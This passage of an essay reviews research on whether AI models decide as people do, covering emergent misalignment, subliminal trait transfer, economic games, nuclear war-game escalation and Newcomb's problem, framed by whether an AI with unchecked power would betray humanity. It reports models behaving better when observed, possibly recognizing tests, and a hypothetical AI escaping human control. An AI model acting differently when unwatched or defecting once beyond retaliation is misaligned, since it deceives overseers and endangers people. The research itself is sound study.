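A more direct test is to train one network to imitate another and see whether it also generalizes in the same way. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this with small networks in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The networks learned from statements about geometry, such as the distance between two cities, and not from a map. Each city appeared only as a string of characters.

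The researchers pretrained 278 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and their losses on the pretraining statements were within 5% of each other. They then taught each network a new task, finding the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. The examples for this task never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. The median network got 89% on new problems of the kind it had practiced. On problems that combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 networks reached 30%.

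Yang and Park next used one of the best networks as a teacher and two of the worst as students. In one version, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next character on ordinary pretraining text. The students' most likely next character had already matched the teacher's 81% of the time, and training raised this to 83–84%, but their accuracy on the mixed problems stayed at about 7%. In the other version, they made the students' internal activity more like the teacher's, and accuracy on the mixed problems rose to 27% and 28%.

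This experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to a model learning from human text, and it supports the critics. The students got better at reproducing the teacher's behavior but didn't learn to handle new cases the way it did. However, the imitation began after the students had formed their own picture of the world, and it barely increased their agreement with the teacher, which was already high. A language model learns from human text from the start, and that text is far richer than statements about distances between cities.

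The experiment also gives defenders a better argument than behavioral similarity. If internal representations carry over to new cases, showing that models represent situations as people do is stronger evidence than more matching sentences. Yang and Park found the same effect of copying representations in two small language models from the Pythia family. In the smaller one, copying a strong model's deep layers raised a weak model's accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 26% to 40%, while copying early layers had no effect. But the evidence that models converge on shared representations is strongest for the layers that process the input, which may not be the layers that matter for new cases.

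### Separately trained models on unfamiliar questions

Models from different companies differ in design, data and post-training, but on questions with right and wrong answers they often agree, even when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both make a mistake. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

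English-language training data probably covers Colombian law thinly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on it, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. Some of that correlation doesn't require similar thinking, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster. But this is also true of people, whose errors are much less correlated.

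None of these questions is very strange. The best example of material outside the training distribution comes from *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), in which models rated the quality of teaching from transcripts of real elementary school lessons. Such transcripts are largely absent from the internet text that models learn from. The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with those of expert human raters. The models seemed to share a rough idea of good teaching that differed from the experts' idea.

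Results like this support only half of the defenders' case. They suggest that training favors a small group of functions rather than leaving endless rivals equally likely. But if separately trained models all settle on the same rival, they will agree with each other and disagree with us. In that case, we can't use how often models agree with one another to estimate s, the probability that a model's decision function matches ours.

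Post-training may account for some of the convergence. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers to everyday requests from 105 models and scored how surprising each model's answers were, given what the others said. Frontier models from American companies averaged 1.54 bits, roughly the score for always giving answers that 34% of the other models gave. Models that hobbyists had adapted, often to play characters, averaged 2.50 bits, which corresponds to about 18%. The models with the least surprising answers were mostly assistants with a lot of post-training.

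Models may also agree less when the text is less natural. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared attention patterns in 67 models and found less agreement on generated text than on natural text. Similar attention doesn't guarantee similar choices, so this is only indirect evidence about decisions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also study generalization by changing one narrow part of a model's behavior and observing what else changes. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment this way. In emergent misalignment, bad behavior spreads from a narrow task to unrelated questions. Other researchers have since produced the effect with many datasets and model families.

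Suppose the training examples show an assistant giving harmful answers in one field. The rules "be harmful in this field" and "be harmful" both fit every example. Models trained on such examples often learned something closer to the broader rule, though most people would probably have expected them to learn the narrower one.

It matters to defenders that the shift follows a pattern people recognize, since we suspect that someone who harms others at work might also do so at home. This fits the persona account, in which the model comes to play a worse character. There is also some regularity inside the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between words) that contributed most to the misbehavior. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. Restoring the original output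 of the top five heads reduced the misbehavior more than doing the same for randomly chosen heads.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better, and found no strong example. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would bring out bad answers. Both results suggest that the pretrained model largely determines how the change spreads, as defenders would expect.

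Critics can reply that researchers recognized the pattern only after seeing it. Explaining a result in human terms is much easier than predicting it, and people deciding whether to trust an AI need the prediction. A person would not necessarily change in this way, either. An actor who spends a year playing a poisoner doesn't usually start poisoning people, because the actor keeps the role separate from everything else.

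In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehavior in eight models that they fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers also warn that the usual tests can make a loss of ability look like bad intentions, and that the results depend on a small set of questions and on how the answers are graded.

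Predictions of how fine-tuning will change a model's behavior are improving but still rough. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that estimates unintended changes before fine-tuning. In one test, searching the training data for warning signs gave an estimate of 0%, the new method gave 23.2%, and the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The new method correctly predicted that the behavior would increase, but it underestimated the rate by about 40 percentage points.

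Emergent misalignment therefore raises one of the two probabilities that make up s and lowers the other. It makes it more likely that a model handles new situations by playing a humanlike character, but less certain that this character decides as people generally would, because a small amount of training on one subject can replace that character with a worse one.

### Traits that pass through numbers

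Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cats.

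Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same settings, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each setting affects many behaviors, so those that make the teacher favor cats also slightly change its lists. A student with the same starting settings has to change in a similar way to reproduce the lists, so it also comes to favor cats. A student with different starting settings can match the lists through changes unrelated to cats. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models with independent starting settings.

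In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with models whose origins they could compare precisely. They counted a transfer as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every student in a comparison group did. The results for small Pythia models follow.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
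|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting numbers, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a common origin, but it is far stronger with one. The gap was smaller in OLMo, another family of models, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that differed in both starting numbers and data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the internal patterns behind a trait carried over between two variants of one OLMo model, but not between models from different families.

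Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually disappeared when the student's opening instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training a whole model, though a small one. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the effect was larger in Qwen models than in Gemma models and essentially absent in Ministral.

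Whatever its exact conditions, subliminal learning shows that what a learner takes from data can depend on where the learner started. A student model unrelated to its teacher can reproduce the teacher's number lists without picking up the teacher's preference for cats. If we treat human authors as the teachers, a language model is a student with a completely different starting point, and it can likewise reproduce the traces that human dispositions leave in text without acquiring the dispositions.

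But much of what people write about trust and betrayal is explicit. Tang and colleagues mention two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary prose, even after the researchers had filtered it. Defenders can reasonably expect models to learn the attitudes that people express. They have less reason to expect models to learn what would determine a person's behavior with unlimited power, since people rarely know this about themselves and can't put it in writing.

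### From test scores to a single choice

All these experiments measure average agreement over many questions. Whether to betray humanity would be a single question, and we can't infer from an average whether two systems would agree on it. Nobody could have predicted from the 93% agreement between copies of BERT that they would disagree about who thanked whom. McCoy and colleagues knew to test this because linguists understand grammar well enough to guess which shortcuts a network might take. There is no comparable list of shortcuts that a network might learn in place of loyalty.

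High agreement doesn't imply a high C, either. If we know that 19% of training runs would get a particular sentence right, two runs agree on it with probability 0.19² + 0.81² ≈ 0.69. But C, calculated for right answers instead of cooperation, is zero, as it was with Soares's rock.

If we don't know the percentage, one run's answer is evidence about it. Suppose every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. Then the second run has a 2/3 chance of being right if the first is right, and a 1/3 chance if the first is wrong. C is then 1/3, which is still too low for a selfish player in Christiano's game. C shrinks as we observe more runs, as it does for Christiano's players who have watched many others, even though the networks share a design and a training set.

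Nearly all the tests had correct answers, too. More capable models agree more often, partly because they are right more often, and shared mistakes account for some of the rest. There is no answer key for whether to keep a promise to someone who can no longer enforce it. Two systems could become equally good at law and forecasting without any pressure to answer that question the same way.

Researchers found the 0% to 66% range in BERT because they could compare 100 copies. Repeating the pretraining of even a moderately large model is expensive, and the studies of models with billions of parameters used only a few seeds. The system that faces the decision may well have been trained only once, in which case people couldn't measure how differently a system from another training run would have chosen.

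## Whether models still choose as people do when cases grow strange and stakes rise

Researchers can compare a model with people by giving one model and a group of people the same decision and seeing whether they choose alike, which doesn't require training the model a hundred times. As the decisions become less like anything in human text, the match should get worse if the critics are right and mostly hold if the defenders are.

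No study tests one model on choices ranging from everyday to extreme. The experiments use different models, games and ways of measuring how closely models match people, so a worse score on a stranger task doesn't always mean the strangeness caused it. Several tested models that are now two or three years old.

### Familiar games

Short conversations are among the most familiar tasks for a language model, and models now do very well at them. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), people talked to a human and a machine and had to say which was which. With suitable prompting, three AI systems passed for human at least half the time.

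Decisions are a harder test. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared two early versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on an economics teaching platform. In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to share with someone who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other person can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Each chatbot played each role 30 times.

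The researchers drew one choice at random from a chatbot and one from a person and asked which was more common among people. On average, ChatGPT-4 did at least as well as a randomly chosen person, while the older ChatGPT-3 did worse. But this scoring rewards typical choices, so a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would never lose, even though no real population behaves so uniformly. ChatGPT-4 came close to doing this in the two sharing games, where it offered an equal split every time.

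The chatbots cooperated much more than people did in the prisoner's dilemma, which the players repeated for five rounds. About 45% of people cooperated in the first round, compared with 77% and 92% for the two chatbots. Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots' choices across the games fit best with giving equal weight to their own payoff and the other player's. That is more than enough kindness to justify cooperating in Christiano's game. If these chatbots really had such preferences, their kindness would make them safe partners, and C would be zero.

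### A model trained on human choices

The most ambitious attempt to match human decisions is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on the records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Given the instructions and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

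The researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. They also used three experiments, each less like the training data than the one before. The first replaced the spaceships in a training task with magic carpets. The second offered three slot machines, while the closest training experiments had two. The third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

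They averaged −log P over the choices people made, where P is the probability a model assigned to each choice. Converting each model's average back into a probability gives the typical value of P for that model.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
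| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the experiments offered different numbers of options. Centaur did best in every row, and Binz and colleagues report similar success on six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. This is good evidence for the defenders, because Centaur kept its advantage through changes in both story and structure. Plain Llama, trained mostly on ordinary text, predicted new participants almost as well as models that psychologists had built for the purpose, which also supports the defenders.

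Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one. Centaur beat the specialized models even when the researchers gave it no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of past choices.

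Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the text in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it saw only the choices. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

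The false order is the weakest of these tests. The rest of the text still showed a participant who wasn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor would expect that person to keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the damaged versions, so it was using some of the task information. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success in scenarios it had never encountered. One commentator interviewed there thought the criticism shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider research program.

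Even so, the shortcut is a real example of a rival function. "People tend to continue as they have been going" predicts many choices in a long experiment, but it doesn't help predict a decision that someone makes only once. Centaur's best results come when its input includes many of a person's earlier choices, and the choice of whether to betray humanity would have no earlier rounds.

Centaur also behaves unlike people on tasks where human limitations matter. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics noted it recalls more digits than people can and produces superhuman reaction times. Predicting a choice differs from being disposed to make it, as Yudkowsky's example of the actress illustrates. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects to treating replicated behavior as a sign that the model shares the mechanisms of human thought.

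### Games that models know less well

A model might match people in a famous game because its training data describes the results. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the less famous 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra shekels.

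If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which earns you 39. If you expect them to have thought of that, your best request is 18, and so on. The number a player picks shows how many steps of this reasoning they take. In the original experiment with 108 people, the most common choice was 17, which takes three steps.

Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20, which reflects one step of reasoning or none. GPT-3.5 spread its choices more widely than people did. No model's distribution of answers matched the human one, and larger models were not reliably closer to it. The answers also changed when the researchers translated the instructions or told the model to play as a human, although the rules stayed the same.

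Showing the models examples of human play brought their own play only slightly closer to it. The one exception was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on the human results, and they thought it was merely copying those results. Centaur also failed, despite being trained on 10 million human choices.

The models could recite the instructions of classic games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not the instructions of this one. This is consistent with the suspicion that memorization explains some of their earlier success, but it isn't proof, because the games also differ in other ways. The models are also outdated now, and the training data of newer ones may include descriptions of this experiment.

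*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested memory more directly by changing the payoffs of well-known games. In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer normally gets nothing, though people often reject low offers anyway. In the altered version, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100, so accepting 30 is clearly a mistake.

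Twelve open models played, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Only one set its threshold where the new payoffs required, and it was the only one whose training emphasized reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another developed a threshold only after the payoffs changed, and put it where people put theirs in the ordinary game. People who understood the new rules would presumably have adjusted, though no human group played the altered version.

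The same study found that models can start a game playing like people and stop doing so by the end. In a public goods game, four players repeatedly choose how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People start by giving about half of what they have and give less as the game goes on. Eight of eleven models matched people in the first round, but none matched them at the end. The models were small, which limits what this result tells us about frontier systems.

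Trivial changes could also matter. One model cooperated 58 percentage points less when Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions. This was unusual, since changes that left the information the same moved behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content did so in 56 of 111. The models were therefore responding mostly to the content of the situation, as defenders would hope, but not always as people do.

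### More generous than people

An AI's departures from human behavior can be good for us. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people and bots running on GPT-4o. In each round, a player with 10 points could invest them in one of two candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate kept whatever they didn't return. Candidates could promise anything beforehand, and they played anonymously, so breaking a promise had no later consequences for them.

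When nobody knew who was a bot, human candidates returned an average of 11.4 of the 30 points and bots returned an average of 19.1. The bots also kept their promises more closely and varied less from one another. Five other leading models behaved much like GPT-4o when given the same instructions.

Each candidate faced a very small version of the situation that worries the critics, since it held someone else's property and could keep it without penalty. The bots treated people better than other people did. But if an AI's function differs from ours when it has 30 points to divide, we can't use its likeness to us to predict what it will do with more.

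### The last round

The last round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds is a slightly better model of the decisive choice, because it is the only round in which a player can defect without fearing retaliation. In a ten-round game, the rules "cooperate" and "cooperate while the other player can retaliate" lead to the same moves for nine rounds and different moves in the tenth.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games of this kind, against each other and against fixed strategies. In the final round, human cooperation typically falls to between 10% and 20%, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round, and then dropped to zero. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

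One of these models cooperated much more than people at the end, and another cooperated less than people after nine fairly cooperative rounds. Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from frequent mentions of trust and reputation through round nine to words like "strategic" and "defect" in round ten.

This probably isn't a strange case. Game theory textbooks explain why a rational player defects in the last round, so Gemini was probably following human writing closely. But human writing also includes examples of people who don't defect, and the two models followed different parts of it. Knowing that a model follows human writing therefore tells us little about which choice it will make.

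Averaged over all rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round games, which are only loosely comparable. Rates also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smallest models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash line. Affonso attributes these differences mainly to how each company trains its models. If so, one version's match with human behavior is weak evidence that the next version will match it too.

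### War games and nuclear crises

War games involve much higher stakes. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had eight copies of a model act as the governments of eight countries for 14 simulated days. According to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. But no people played the same game, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

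*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did have an unusually good human comparison group of 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The scenario was a crisis in the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. The players advised the president and set the rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to plan a response.

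GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 simulated games in the main comparison, with 21 possible actions over the two stages. For 16 of those actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts probably overstate the match, because a comparison with only 48 human teams could easily miss some real differences.

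The overall match concealed a pattern of disagreement about the use of force, the game's main subject. All three models were more inclined than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets.

Each model wrote out a discussion among six imaginary experts. Describing these experts as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference, though real people with such different characters would be unlikely to give the same advice. This counts against the hope that a model works out what a character would do from that character's traits, at least for these models, which are now old.

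The clearest sign of trouble was that GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the president's instructions to players were added to the briefing. Those instructions were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. A model could defend firing more often as a way to protect service members, but it isn't an obvious way to follow an order to avoid escalation.

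In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most games but rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, much as Gemini's behavior changed in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma.

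Payne's study had no human players, and history doesn't provide a fair comparison. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the leaders who held back in real crises could have lost their cities rather than just a game. A fair comparison would need people to play the same simulation, and some of them might also use nuclear weapons, knowing that nobody would die.

### How people change with the stakes

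Even if an AI decided exactly as people do, we would still need to know what people do when the stakes are enormous. Experiments with small sums are a poor guide to that.

People in ultimatum games often reject low offers, giving up money to punish unfairness. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they still do this when the stakes are large. The study took place in poor villages in northeast India, where the researchers could afford to offer sums that were very large by local standards. The amount to divide ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and the instructions encouraged low offers so that there would be many to study. As the amount grew, people became less likely to reject the same unfair share, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost no offers.

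A model that had learned only from games over small sums would correctly predict that people punish unfairness in those games. It would be wrong about the games with the largest sums, unless it had also learned that people stop punishing unfairness when doing so becomes expensive.

Cooperation also changes with the stakes. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied the British television program *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose whether to split or steal a pot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

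About 53% of contestants chose to split. Suppose the pot is $20,000 and your choice tells you nothing about the other contestant's. You can then expect 0.53 × $10,000 = $5,300 by splitting and 0.53 × $20,000 = $10,600 by stealing. Splitting would earn you more only if the other contestant were more than twice as likely to split when you split as when you steal. So with a pot that size, roughly half of the contestants gave up about $5,000 on average, unless they thought their choices were strongly linked.

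Contestants cooperated more when the pot was small by the show's standards, even if it would have been large for a laboratory experiment. The researchers suggest that such amounts seemed trivial next to the sums contestants had seen earlier in the show. They also found little evidence that contestants split because they expected the other player to. The contestants had talked to each other and knew that millions of viewers were watching, so they may have behaved better than they would have in private.

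In both studies, people acted more in their own material interest as the amounts grew. This weakens the hope that a humanlike AI would be safe, because the stakes in deciding what happens to humanity are far higher than in any village experiment or game show. But the trend may not hold at those stakes. About half of the contestants still chose to split, and a person asked to betray all of humanity might refuse for reasons that don't arise when only money is at stake.

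The studies also make it harder to define a match with people. If half of the contestants split and half steal, a model can match the overall rate and still disagree with any particular contestant about half the time. To estimate s, we would first have to decide which people to compare the model with.

### Imaginary stakes

In all the comparisons with models, the stakes were imaginary for the models. Mei and colleagues say they couldn't pay the chatbots, so they asked how the chatbots would behave. Gemini faced no consequences for losing a round, and the conflict in the Taiwan Strait was fictional.

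The human data from the war game have a similar weakness, because the experts knew they weren't advising a real president. If models matched them, that would show only that models and people play war games the same way. In the Indian villages and on *Golden Balls*, the money was real, and people's behavior depended on the amount. No one has found a way to give a model a comparable stake in the result.

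Models may also have recognized that they were in a test. The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game are easy to identify from their rules, and Gao and colleagues found that models had memorized the classic games. A model's choices in a famous experiment it recognizes may reflect the literature on that experiment more than what the model would do in a real dispute.

The chatbots in Mei and colleagues' study became significantly more generous when the researchers told them that a third party would see their choices. People often do the same. If models respond to being watched, tests will tend to show them at their best, because someone is always watching a test. No one would be watching an AI that had escaped human control in this way.

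A defender can reply that a model can only act differently in a real case if it can tell the case is real. Current models receive both real and invented situations as text, and a sufficiently realistic test might look the same to them as the real thing. If so, their behavior in that test is good evidence of how they would act in a real case. The reply is weaker for a superintelligence, whose choices would matter more, because it would be much better than present models at working out whether it truly had the power to do as it liked.

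### How well people predict an AI's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people can judge whether an AI will choose as they do. Participants made their own choices in economic problems about risk, patience, sharing and strategy, and predicted what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user, with money depending on the results.

People overestimated how closely the AI's choices would match human ones. In every problem, their average prediction was substantially nearer to the average human choice than to the AI's actual choice. Their individual predictions also tended to vary with their own preferences in each problem.

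We would expect this pattern if people ask themselves what they would do and assume the AI will do something similar. This is often a sensible way to predict another person. But it can make C look high to everyone who uses it on an AI, whatever C really is, because they base their estimates of the AI's choice on what they would choose themselves.

The partner-selection experiments found a related confusion. When the bots were unlabeled, participants expected them to return 13.7 points, about 5 fewer than the bots actually returned, and expected slightly too much from the human candidates. They were not telling the two kinds of partner apart, even though the bots wrote messages more than twice as long. As a result, they chose bots no more often than humans, although the bots were the better investment.

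Labels helped people choose partners. When Jiang and colleagues showed which candidates were bots, people avoided the bots at first, but came to prefer them after learning how each kind of partner behaved. People needed many rounds to correct their first impression, and they lost a few points with each mistake.

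## Whether models agree with one another more than with people about cooperation

A model that plays like people in ordinary games might still reason differently from them about a partner whose choice is linked to its own. Yudkowsky claimed that agents who follow logical decision theory would coordinate well with each other and less well with people. If language models are such agents, they should tend to agree with one another, and disagree with people, about how to treat a similar agent.

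### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the starting point of Soares's argument about bargaining, is the standard test of how someone reasons about such links. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1 million only if a nearly infallible predictor expected you to take only box B. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only box B (one-boxing), because that choice is strong evidence that box B holds the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes (two-boxing), because your choice can't change what they contain and box A adds $1,000 either way.

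The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has nearly the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place. Leaving box A behind corresponds to cooperating, since you give up a sure gain, and a full box B corresponds to the copy cooperating. But cooperating also helps the copy, while one-boxing does nothing for the predictor, so kindness is no reason to one-box. Newcomb's problem is therefore a cleaner test of how someone treats a link between their own choice and another's.

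### How people answer

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to make a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma, which would count against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and leave the other with nothing. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter was disappointed, because he had hoped they would realize that they were all reasoning about the same problem in the same way.

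People also disagree about Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick, who introduced it in print in 1969, found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious but that they split almost evenly on what it was. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test of models from early 2026, also collects figures for people. In one PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 31% favored two-boxing, 21% favored one-boxing and 47% gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, two-boxing was the most common answer, at about 39%. Larger polls of the general public show a slight lead for one-boxing. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an internet forum where Yudkowsky's ideas are influential, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing.

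Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money and 1,305 participants across four studies. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice and set the contents of box B accordingly, and told others that a random device had set them. In the larger of the two studies that made this comparison, 42% to 45% of people took only box B with the AI, compared with 15% with the random device. Over both studies, the odds of taking only box B (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

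Naito and Shirado think the AI shifted people toward evidential reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing earns 3a dollars on average and two-boxing earns 1 + 3(1 − a), so one-boxing earns more only if a is above 2/3. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which would make one-boxing worth $1.86 and two-boxing worth $2.14. Some people presumably rated it higher, but one-boxers' ratings were not significantly higher than two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also wanted to act as they had expected to.

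Human predictors have this effect too. In stories based on Newcomb's problem, people gave up the sure gain 27% of the time when an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

No AI in these experiments predicted anything, so everyone who one-boxed gave up a dollar for nothing. People can make the same mistake with an AI partner if they cooperate because they feel its choice must depend on theirs, when it has already decided.

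### How models answer

Models agree about Newcomb's problem much more than people do. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, all seven models tested, each from a different company, chose to one-box. The paper also tested the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner would avoid smoking because it is evidence of having the condition. All the models that answered chose to smoke, as functional decision theory recommends.

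The agreement weakened on a variation of this famous problem that few people have written about, in which the prize in box B is $1,001 instead of $1 million. One-boxing then has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, while the other models that answered did not. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed 99% accuracy and calculated that one-boxing was worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, but Grok still one-boxed. The test had very few samples from each model, so some of the split may be chance.

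In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a much larger set of questions, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. 407 of them test whether a model understands decision theory, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in some situation. The other 130 ask for the model's own view and have no correct answer.

In the 2024 results, models that understood the theories better tended to favor evidential over causal decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports the same pattern in recent Claude models. The models also moved further toward the evidential answers when they had more computation to think with. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98% of the comprehension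 questions right, so misunderstanding no longer explains much about the best models' answers.

The evidential answers may reflect functional decision theory, which agrees with evidential decision theory on most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that the recommendation matched the evidential answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the two differed, and it chose the functional decision theory answer 10 times.

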